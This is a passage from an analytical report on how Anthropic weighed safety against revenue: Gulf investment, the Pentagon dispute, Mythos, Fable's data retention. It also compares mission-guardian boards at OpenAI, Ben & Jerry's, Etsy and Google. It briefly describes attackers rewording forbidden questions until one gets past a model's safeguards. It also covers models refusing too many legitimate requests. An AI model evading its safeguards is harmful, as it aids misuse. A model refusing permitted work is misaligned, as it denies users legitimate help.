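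Both criticisms could be partly right, since a company can gain from weak rules that match what it already does. But Anthropic also campaigned in 2025 against a federal proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. Most of the industry would have welcomed that proposal, and opposing it annoyed an administration that was also a customer. Anthropic's record on these bills therefore looks mixed rather than cynical. It supported more regulation than its main rivals did, but it didn't support a law that would have required a large sacrifice from it.

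### Gulf investors and Chinese-owned customers

In July 2025 *Wired* published a leaked message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich "dictators", and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The year before, Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for FTX's shares on national security grounds.

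Amodei's reasoning was mainly about the amount of capital available. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more, and thought staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He distinguished between taking money from Gulf states and building large data centres there, which he still opposed because it could give authoritarian governments control over powerful AI. He also saw that investors could gain some influence just by suggesting they might invest more in later rounds. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without concessions and refuse if the investors asked for any.

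Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the $13 billion round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined the $30 billion round in February 2026. No concession has become public. But the leaked message is unusually good evidence because Amodei wrote it for colleagues rather than the public. In it, he recommended giving up a principle that made it harder to stay at the frontier, and said he didn't like doing so.

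Weeks later, in September 2025, Anthropic gave up revenue over a similar concern. It stopped selling Claude to any company more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, even if the company operated elsewhere. Until then, a Chinese group could get access through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

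Anthropic said it set the limits because such companies might have to share data with their governments or help their intelligence services. It also warned that they could use Claude's answers to train competing models, a technique called distillation. The limits therefore protected the business as well as national security, though a company interested only in sales would more likely have tried to stop the copying while keeping its other customers. The limits were also consistent with Amodei's public support for tighter controls on chip sales to China.

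### The Pentagon dispute

The most expensive conflict began with a fairly small contract, a $200 million deal that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

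Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed from military systems within 180 days.

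The label keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, so it affects far more revenue than the original contract. Hegseth had threatened to apply the label before Anthropic refused. Anthropic's finance chief later told a court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Amodei publicly defended Anthropic's refusal, arguing that current AI wasn't reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democracy. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline, so the refusal didn't deny the military a capable model.

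Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. It won the first case in August, when a federal judge in California called that designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government in the second case.

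Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent military uses the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This precedent is awkward for a company with safety commitments because, under that reasoning, a supplier's willingness to restrict its own product can be grounds for excluding it.

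On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they were hostile, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argued that the department had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

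Some outside lawyers think Anthropic has a good case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) called a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on 20 November, and the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude in the meantime.

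Anthropic's business did well anyway. Claude became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store within days of the refusal, and revenue more than doubled in the second quarter. Amodei couldn't have counted on that in February. We can't tell how much higher revenue would have been without the label, but the label didn't stop the fastest growth in the company's history.

### The limited release of Mythos

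In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the general public. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in software, including in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker could have used the same ability to break into those systems.

Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws before similar models became common. Under this programme, called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay five times the price of Opus, then its best model on general sale.

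The restriction lasted about nine weeks in its original form. On 9 June the company released the next version under two names. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as "for the public" and Claude Mythos 5 as "for a vetted few". Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the two share an underlying model, and that Fable has additional safeguards, mainly against misuse in hacking and biology.

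This case most resembles the choice that critics worry about, because Anthropic had a finished model that many customers wanted and withheld it from most of them. Executives made the decision, though they reportedly involved the Trust. No law required them to withhold the model, and waiting was risky because OpenAI was close behind.

The revenue Anthropic gave up by limiting the release is hard to estimate, and it may have been modest. Anthropic was short of compute in 2026, so it could use chips that weren't running Mythos to serve customers already waiting for other models. The announcement also advertised Anthropic's exceptionally capable model to every large company. Security was probably the main reason for the limited release, since the flaws were real and defenders needed time to repair them. But the chip shortage would have made a limited release sensible for a purely commercial company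 too.

### Fable's data-retention rule

Many business customers disliked Fable's data retention terms. Some of them had zero data retention contracts, under which Anthropic stored none of their prompts or Claude's answers. To use Fable, they had to let Anthropic keep both for 30 days. Anthropic could keep anything it flagged as harmful for up to two years, and a small group of approved staff could read it.

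Anthropic's specific safety reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might reword a forbidden question hundreds of times until one version gets past the safeguards, or spread the steps of a hacking campaign over several accounts. Software that checks each request and immediately deletes it can't link one request to another. OpenAI accepted the same point about detection. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of a user who asks about a company's software weaknesses in one conversation and about remote access in another.

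The rule cost Anthropic sales almost immediately. Microsoft, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, told its employees not to use Fable, according to *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many other businesses also declined the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, wouldn't run its verified tests on Fable because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

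In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that its business might suffer unless competitors adopted something similar. Competitors did not do so. That month OpenAI promised approved business customers zero retention on its most capable models and previewed a system for spotting misuse without letting its staff read the prompts.

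By early September Anthropic had announced a replacement. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software scans it for signs of misuse. Warnings go to the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest American banks. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

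The new system still lets Anthropic look for patterns over time, which was the point of the original rule. It should work well when a thief steals an employee's password, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It is weaker when the misuse comes from the customer or from the people who receive the warnings. That may be rare among large banks, but Anthropic gave up a way to check for itself.

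The interim arrangement was a larger concession. Until the replacement was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no retention. Anthropic had written in June that detecting these threats "requires temporarily retaining prompts and outputs". Within three months it was waiving retention for some customers, while a competitor was offering them better terms. Anthropic still had safeguards that checked each request as it arrived, and it chose who was eligible, so the added danger was probably small.

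Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much revenue the retention rule cost. Mowshowitz listed it among the reasons for the company's slower third quarter and noted that Anthropic discusses it in the prospectus. But customers who rejected Fable could keep using older Claude models without retention, so Anthropic didn't lose all their business. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable entirely after an American export-control order restricted foreigners' access. That withdrawal would have reduced sales whatever the retention terms were. The rule was a real safety measure that lost some sales, and commercial pressure helped to soften it.

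### Whether safety attracts customers

Anthropic's prospectus presents safety as something that draws businesses to Claude. The headline of Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* also credits the focus on safety with helping the company. If this is generally true, safety and revenue mostly don't conflict, and shareholders should want Anthropic to be careful.

Anthropic's reputation for safety probably helps it win customers such as banks, which need to know that an AI agent working on their systems will follow instructions and won't leak confidential files. The rush to download Claude after the Pentagon dispute suggests that some consumers also like a company with principles.

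Customers will pay for safety that protects them, but the Fable episode shows that they are much less willing to accept safety that mainly protects other people, such as monitoring for cyberattacks or refusing questions that a terrorist might ask. From its own point of view, a bank can reasonably want a reliable model and also object to the supplier keeping its data. Most of the catastrophic risks that worried Anthropic's founders would fall on people who aren't its customers.

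Refusals caused a similar dispute. Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos around the start of September after customers complained that the models refused too many legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the update would reduce interventions by 85% on medical and biology questions and, for some users, by roughly 60% on cybersecurity. That same week, OpenAI was limiting the most powerful hacking abilities of its new model, Astra, to trusted testers.

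Interventions can fall sharply without any loss of safety. If most of the blocked questions came from doctors and students, a more accurate filter could let them through and still stop the dangerous ones. But Anthropic's figures cover only interventions, not how many dangerous requests now get an answer. The company was weeks from publishing its prospectus and had a strong reason to please customers, so outsiders would need that missing number to tell whether the change was an improvement.

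Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is much more critical. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" for marketing and paid too little attention to harm from existing AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The company's sacrifices are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety was only marketing. Her complaint about priorities is fairer, although Fable's retention rule was partly aimed at fraud and hacking that were already happening.

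The sales pitch may also change what Anthropic says about itself. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. Investors who bought shares because they had read that safety helps sales may be less patient with safety measures that don't.

One unresolved conflict concerns customers who break Anthropic's rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports the company's warning that stricter enforcement may affect its revenue and growth, though the timing and size of any effect are uncertain. Anthropic's reputation can't resolve this conflict, since these customers would prefer less enforcement.

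### Why these cases may be misleading

Anthropic itself disclosed most of its sacrifices. It described the 2022 delay in an essay, announced the limits on Chinese-owned companies, and presented Mythos with a major publicity campaign. The Gulf message became public only because someone leaked it. A company has good reason to publicise its sacrifices, but little reason to announce that safety staff asked for another month of testing and were overruled.

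Problems can also stay hidden for a long time. For eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. To its credit, the company disclosed this in its August risk report. There is no sign that it switched the filters off to save money, but the long delay suggests that a decision to put revenue ahead of safety could also go unreported.

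A fairer sample would include every major release since 2023, whether or not Anthropic drew attention to it. For each release, we would want to know whether anyone asked to postpone it, how long a delay they wanted, and who decided. Board minutes and internal messages might answer these questions, but outsiders don't have them.

Anthropic also made all of these decisions before the listing, although the last change to Fable's terms reached customers four days after it. The founders made most of them, at a time when investors were friendly and there was no public share price. The record is therefore better evidence about the founders than about the Trust, the board or public benefit law. It remains relevant because the founders still control the general shareholder vote. It will be much less useful for predicting how Anthropic behaves after they leave, or if their views change.

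### Which decisions were costly enough to be informative

The table compares the cases in which Anthropic gave up or risked revenue. The percentages are based on run-rate revenue of about $5 billion for August 2025 and $14 billion for February 2026.

| Decision | Likely cost | Share of run-rate revenue | Commercial reason to do the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holding back the first Claude | Very large, but only in hindsight | No revenue yet | Too few staff to serve a mass market |
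| Limits on Chinese-owned customers | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | About 4% to 6%, if $200 million to $300 million | Makes Claude harder to copy |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | $200 million contract, plus possible losses in the billions | 1.4% for the contract, 7% for each further billion | Publicity, and support from staff |
| Limited release of Mythos | Unknown | Unknown | Shortage of compute |
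| Fable's retention rule | Unknown | Unknown | Fewer attacks to answer for |

The Pentagon refusal is the most informative of these decisions. Amodei knew about the threat, the possible losses were large, and the government could retaliate in many ways. Refusing helped Anthropic's publicity and staff morale, but a company focused on profit would probably have found a way to accept the terms, as OpenAI did. The limits on Chinese-owned customers are the second most informative, since Anthropic gave up a noticeable share of existing sales. The 2022 delay shows that the founders were cautious when they had little to lose.

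Fable's retention rule may be the best guide to how Anthropic responds to ordinary commercial pressure. Anthropic adopted an unpopular safeguard, knowing it might lose sales, then relaxed it within three months, after a competitor offered better terms. It worked hard to keep most of the protection, which a more cynical company might not have done.

Anthropic has turned down particular customers and contracts, even valuable ones. But when a commitment or an impression it had given earlier threatened its place at the frontier, as with Claude 3 and the Gulf investment, it chose to stay there. Delaying its best model by six months while rivals sold something similar would also threaten that place. The nearest precedent for such a delay is Mythos, and Anthropic had a public version of it on sale after nine weeks.

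## How other companies with a protected mission have fared

Anthropic went public too recently for its own record to show how its mission will fare under public shareholders. Other companies have tried to protect a mission from investors, and legal scholars have drawn on some of those cases to predict what will happen at Anthropic. Most predictions are pessimistic, but scholars disagree about what will go wrong.

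### Why scholars expect profit to win

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 survey of AI, starts from a 2017 theory of why listed companies tend to lose their social commitments even when many shareholders support them. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who proposed the theory, called this "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to raise its profits by polluting more. Each shareholder may dislike the pollution, but one person's shares won't decide the outcome, so nobody feels responsible and most people sell. Directors who see this coming adopt the dirtier strategy themselves, to keep the bidder away. They also tend to think, often wrongly, that the law requires them to maximise profit.

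Their remedies all move power away from ordinary shareholders, for example by giving founders extra votes or letting a board choose its own successors. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something like this. The chapter argues that both companies were guarding against the wrong people. A young AI company can rarely pay entirely in cash for the scarce researchers and compute it depends on, so it pays partly in shares. Its staff and suppliers then want profits as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving or cutting off its supplies. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will push AI companies towards profit even if shareholders can't.

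This fits Anthropic's suppliers well, since their leverage doesn't come from votes, but it fits the employees less well now that the company has listed. The chapter was about private companies, where staff had few chances to sell their shares and one bad week could make all of them worthless. Anthropic's employees can now start selling their shares, so they have less at stake in any single board decision.

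The chapter also discusses paying staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. Someone would have to measure safety fairly, and harm might appear long after a typical three-year award had paid out. The company could also borrow on unusual terms, for example by issuing bonds that it needn't repay if it meets its social goals. According to the chapter, AI startups probably couldn't find enough buyers, partly because they couldn't sell to the general public. Anthropic's listing now lets it do so, which makes this idea more practical.

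*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board safety committee. The main advantage of a legal requirement is that founders and shareholders couldn't abolish the committee. But Anthropic already has one, so the law would change little there unless it also specified what the committee could stop. The law would also have to cover companies after they go public.

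Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, was the first to apply amoral drift to AI companies, in an article published weeks after OpenAI's 2023 crisis. He thought these companies needed so much outside money that even creative structures would "struggle to tame the profit motive". In earlier work with Lucian Bebchuk, he argued that directors favour shareholders because investors appoint them and their pay often depends on the share price. At Anthropic, the Trust changes who appoints most of the directors, but it doesn't stop the company from paying them in stock.

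In November 2026, Tallarita discussed Anthropic's prospectus on a podcast. *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) lists the subjects discussed, including the Trust, the share classes and what could make safety precautions last. On the last of these, Tallarita argued in 2023 that good corporate governance can help for a while, but that governments will have to control catastrophic risks from AI much as they control nuclear proliferation. This seems right for dangers that no single company can prevent, but it leaves open how well a company's own rules work in the meantime. The best evidence on that comes from companies that have tried such rules.

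### OpenAI's directors and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft and others could invest. The nonprofit's directors had much more power than Anthropic's trustees. They kept full control of the subsidiary, chose their own successors and capped investors' profits. They also warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

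On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion, heard only minutes beforehand. According to Fried and Reiter, an executive told the directors that it couldn't be their duty to let the company die, and one director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission.

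Within three days of Altman's dismissal, more than 90% of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft. They included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed him. Altman was back as chief executive within a week, and only one of the directors who had removed him stayed on the board.

*Amoral Drift* attributes the revolt mainly to money. OpenAI's staff had been expecting to sell shares to outside investors, who began pulling out when Altman left. After he returned, a sale went ahead at a valuation of $80 billion, nearly three times the company's value a year earlier. But the chapter presents this motive as speculation, and employees gave a different reason in a letter that Fan and Nguyen quote, accusing the directors of lacking "competence, judgment and care" for the mission and the staff. The directors had explained very little in public, so many employees could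 have believed this whatever their shares were worth.

Outsiders also disagree about how much safety concerns contributed to the dismissal. Press reports at the time described a struggle between people who wanted to sell products quickly and people who feared the consequences. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that a later independent review blamed a breakdown in trust. According to OpenAI's summary of that review, the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety. The company commissioned the review, which is a reason for some caution. But if the summary is accurate, we can learn little from the crisis about what happens when directors try to stop a dangerous model.

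The crisis is much better evidence that directors with complete legal authority can still lose if the staff refuse to accept their decision. The directors chosen by Anthropic's Trust would face the same problem if they suddenly tried to replace Dario Amodei, since competitors would gladly hire his researchers. They would have a better chance if they asked for a delay and showed employees the test results that worried them.

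### What OpenAI's nonprofit still controls

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The plan would have left the nonprofit with a large stake but no control, and removed the cap on investors' profits. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. The nonprofit couldn't give up control without the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the conversion that October.

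The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the PBC. At the time of the change it owned 26% of the shares, Microsoft owned 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. The Foundation can veto changes to the company's purpose and some large transactions. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model even if it passes the company's own risk tests. The charter forbids the PBC's directors from considering shareholders' profits when they decide safety and security questions.

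On paper, these protections are much stronger than Anthropic's, which include no ban on weighing profit against safety and no published veto over releases. OpenAI's commitments can also be enforced from outside, by two attorneys general who can intervene if the Foundation neglects its mission. Much of this comes from OpenAI's origins as a charity. Fried told Fortune that nobody ever looked at OpenAI's structure and judged it the best one possible (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

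But the protections depend heavily on a small group of people. All but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the PBC's board when the new structure began, so mostly the same people ran the company and were supposed to check it. Fried said Altman had chosen the current board himself. State attorneys general also have few staff to watch many charities, and Fried thought OpenAI might ask them to relax the terms if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public.

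Donors have had less success than the attorneys general. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI much of its early money, sued it, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. A federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

### How Ben & Jerry's fell out with Unilever

The consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Ben & Jerry's had long supported progressive causes, and Unilever agreed to an unusual board to preserve that tradition. Nine of the board's 11 directors were independent and chose their own successors. They were responsible for the social mission and the brand's integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

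For two decades, the two sides settled their disputes privately. The independent directors say they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont in 2008. If so, they saved jobs that an ordinary subsidiary would probably have cut.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors decided to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Israeli law didn't let the local licensee refuse to sell there while selling in the rest of the country, so Ben & Jerry's announced that it wouldn't renew his licence. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence to the announcement saying that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent directors publicly disowned the addition.

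Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and the licensee sued. Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by giving him the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors sued Unilever the next month. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and give $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups. The directors sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and social media posts.

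Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit for the Ben & Jerry's board, which removed its chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign the company's code of conduct. By late January 2026, the only directors left were two Magnum had appointed, though the former directors were challenging the changes in court.

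Unilever defeated Ben & Jerry's independent board without abolishing it. Unilever controlled the chief executive and the assets, so it could transfer the Israeli business to someone else. Magnum then changed who was eligible to be a director. Anthropic's founders have somewhat similar advantages over the Trust, since they manage the company and have influence over the Trust's fourth board seat.

### The argument that guardians can make things worse

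In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter study what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who choose their own successors. They know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with investors whose interests might sharply conflict with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

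Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians have no financial reason to do their job well. A company can measure profit and reward managers for increasing it, but nobody can reliably measure how much a director has benefited humanity. The guardians also answer to nobody if investors can't remove them. Critics usually expect guardians to give in to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter also warn of what they call "Ben & Jerry's risk", that guardians might do too much, hurting investors and damaging their own mission.

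Some argue that boards meant to protect a company's mission have already failed to do so twice. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the occupied territories, but the licensee ended up with permanent rights to sell there. OpenAI's directors thought Sam Altman couldn't be trusted, but he ended up staying and most of them left. Researchers known for their concern about safety later left, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both founded competing companies.

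Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic safer because its shareholders had what the two called a "kill switch", the power to override the Trust. They expected trustees who knew about this power to avoid decisions that most investors would find unreasonable. They also noted that Anthropic's trustees, unlike the OpenAI Foundation's directors, may take profit into account.

They exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk, two successful companies controlled by mission-driven bodies, because those missions depend on profit. The trust behind Hershey spends its dividends on a school, and the foundation behind Novo Nordisk spends its dividends on medical research. The exclusion makes sense because neither body has much reason to hold back a profitable product.

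They also accept that guardians can work well for a long time and that the directors in both cases may have had other motives. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. This matters because the paper criticizes the guardians much more than the companies they fought.

The dispute was certainly expensive and embarrassing, but nobody has shown that the guardians cost shareholders billions. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement. But Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and the article they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. Unilever's chief executive later announced his retirement, but he had also failed in an attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK. Gioino puts the states' sales of Unilever holdings at almost $1 billion,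 less than 1% of the company's value.

It is also debatable whether the guardians' actions backfired. If Ben & Jerry's directors had done nothing, Unilever would presumably have renewed the licence and the sales would have continued. Acting left the directors worse off mainly because they lost the chance to stop those sales later. At OpenAI, safety-minded staff were leaving before the board tried to dismiss Altman, and Anthropic's founders had left about three years earlier. The failed dismissal probably drove more of them out, but we can't tell how many would have stayed without it.

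In both cases the guardians failed because they couldn't carry out their decisions. Ben & Jerry's directors didn't control the assets, and OpenAI's didn't have the support of the staff. Making guardians easier to dismiss would protect investors but weaken the mission further. Giving them a narrow power that they could use without putting the whole company at risk would help more, such as the right to delay one model for six months based on specific test results. OpenAI's directors had no obvious middle course between accepting Altman's leadership and removing him.

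Fried and Reiter could answer that guardians might misuse even a narrow power, and that competitors would take the business Anthropic gave up. The second objection is serious for a long pause but matters less for a six-month delay.

Fried and Reiter's praise for the kill switch is also out of date, because since the listing, outside investors reportedly can no longer use it without the founders. Their argument implies that those investors now face more risk from the trustees than they did in May 2026. In practice, the trustees seem much more likely to do too little than too much, given their limited power and the long vacancies among them.

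### Listed companies with weaker protection

Most listed companies with a social mission have nothing like the Trust. Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became a PBC with nearly all votes cast in favor. Shortly before Anthropic's listing, it was the largest listed PBC in the United States, worth about $40 billion. Its stated purpose is to make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs, most of which a software company would want to do anyway.

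Warby Parker sells glasses and gives away a pair for each one it sells. Lemonade, an insurer, donates part of its unclaimed premiums to charities its customers choose. Both were PBCs when they listed, and both kept the status after their share prices fell by more than three-quarters. That is mildly encouraging, because struggling companies often look for things to cut. But their missions cost little and help attract customers. Lemonade gave away about $2.3 million in 2021 and lost about $241 million that year, so ending the donations would hardly have helped its shareholders.

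As far as the public record shows, none of the three companies has had to give up a large part of its revenue for its mission. They are good evidence that investors will buy shares in a public benefit corporation, but poor evidence of how such a company behaves when pursuing its mission becomes expensive.

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, shows how quickly investors can change a company that has no such protection. It listed in 2015 as a certified B Corp, a nonprofit's label for companies that meet its social and environmental standards. The label gave nobody any power over Etsy's board. By the spring of 2017 the shares were trading below their offer price, and investment funds together had bought about a tenth of the company. One of them publicly criticised Etsy's spending. Etsy replaced its chief executive that May and cut more than a fifth of its staff within months. Later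 that year it let its certification lapse rather than become a PBC, which the nonprofit required.

Etsy's directors knew that shareholders could eventually replace them, and they acted before a shareholder vote took place, so the funds didn't need to win one. The new strategy worked financially, and the share price more than quadrupled within two years. Funds with a tenth of Anthropic's stock would have much less influence, because its directors don't face the threat of being replaced by shareholders.

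Google is a closer comparison because its founders kept control through shares with ten votes each. In their letter to investors before the 2004 listing, Larry Page and Sergey Brin promised to follow the motto "Don't be evil", even if it meant giving up some short-term gains. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its Chinese search engine, sacrificing most of its business there, and other investors couldn't prevent it.

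By 2018, however, Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage and secretly developing a new censored search engine for China. Thousands of employees protested the military work. Google let the contract lapse, promised not to build AI for weapons, and later dropped the Chinese project. In February 2025 it withdrew the promise about weapons, and its executives cited global competition over AI. Page and Brin still held a majority of the votes, so they could have stopped any of these changes.

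Google's history suggests that founder control can protect a mission from investors without protecting it from competition or from the founders changing their minds. Anthropic also cited competitors when it dropped its promise to pause. Google employees used protests to stop a contract, which suggests that employees with shares don't always push for profit. OpenAI employees, by contrast, used their power to restore a chief executive.

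| Company | Who guarded the mission | Their power | What tested it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2019 to 2023 | The nonprofit's directors | Full control of the business | They dismissed Sam Altman | Staff and investors forced his return, and most of the directors left |
| OpenAI since 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation | Appoints every director and can stop a release | No public clash by May 2026 | Unclear |
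| Ben & Jerry's | Independent directors | Control of social mission and brand, but not of assets | They tried to end sales in the occupied territories | Unilever transferred the business, and the directors later lost their seats |
| Hershey and Novo Nordisk | A trust and a foundation | Control of the board | Little conflict, since both missions need profit | The companies have prospered |
| Veeva, Warby Parker and Lemonade | Their own boards | Legal freedom to balance interests | Large falls in share price at Warby Parker and Lemonade | All three remained PBCs |
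| Etsy | Its own board | None beyond that of an ordinary board | Investment funds demanded lower costs | New chief executive, job cuts and no more certification |
| Google | Its founders | A majority of the votes | China, military work and competition in AI | Some costly sacrifices, then weaker promises |

### How much so few cases can predict

The three companies Fried and Reiter discuss don't provide a useful failure rate. Even if they were a random sample, two failures out of three would be statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. They aren't random, because scholars chose to study guardians after two very public disputes, and a board that quietly persuaded its company to be more careful would attract much less attention.

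The companies also differ greatly in size. Unilever paid $326 million for Ben & Jerry's, while Anthropic was worth more than 5,000 times as much at the end of its first day of trading. The Irish Times noted that Anthropic was set to become the most valuable PBC, and it is worth more than 40 times as much as Veeva. A safety decision at Anthropic could change the value of investors' shares by hundreds of billions of dollars, so its directors would face far more pressure than Ben & Jerry's board did over where to sell ice cream. But Anthropic has far more cash to survive a mistake, and a dangerous AI model is a much stronger reason to override investors.

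These cases help in judging which kinds of failure are plausible. Investors are unlikely to force a change of course as they did at Etsy, at least while the Class F share lasts. A gradual change like Google's is much easier to imagine, because it would need only the founders' agreement and a Trust that didn't object. If the trustees did object, OpenAI's experience suggests they would need the support of Anthropic's researchers as well as enough votes on the board.

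We can't predict from these cases when a failure might happen. Etsy changed course two years after it listed, while Ben & Jerry's independent board lasted 21 years before its conflict with Unilever became public. A few years without trouble at Anthropic would therefore be only weak evidence that its structure works.

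## What the prospectus disclosed and how investors and staff responded

By early December 2026, Anthropic had been a listed company for only about two weeks, but the listing had already produced new evidence. Anthropic had to describe its dangers in a prospectus that buyers could sue over, and investors had to decide what to pay for a company that might put safety ahead of their returns.

### From the first filing to the first weeks of trading

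On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A confidential filing lets a company answer the regulator's questions before competitors and the press can read its accounts. Anthropic released the public version on 26 October, weeks after Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic amended the prospectus three times in November.

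Anthropic went public at a bad time for AI companies to sell shares. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that the Nasdaq index had fallen 5.5% in the week before Anthropic announced its price range. Investors also expected stricter regulation after the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* that Anthropic still sold its shares above the range, at $83 each, a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

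| Date in 2026 | Event | Price per share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June | Confidential draft | – |
| 26 October | Public prospectus | – |
| 2 November | First amendment, with third-quarter results | – |
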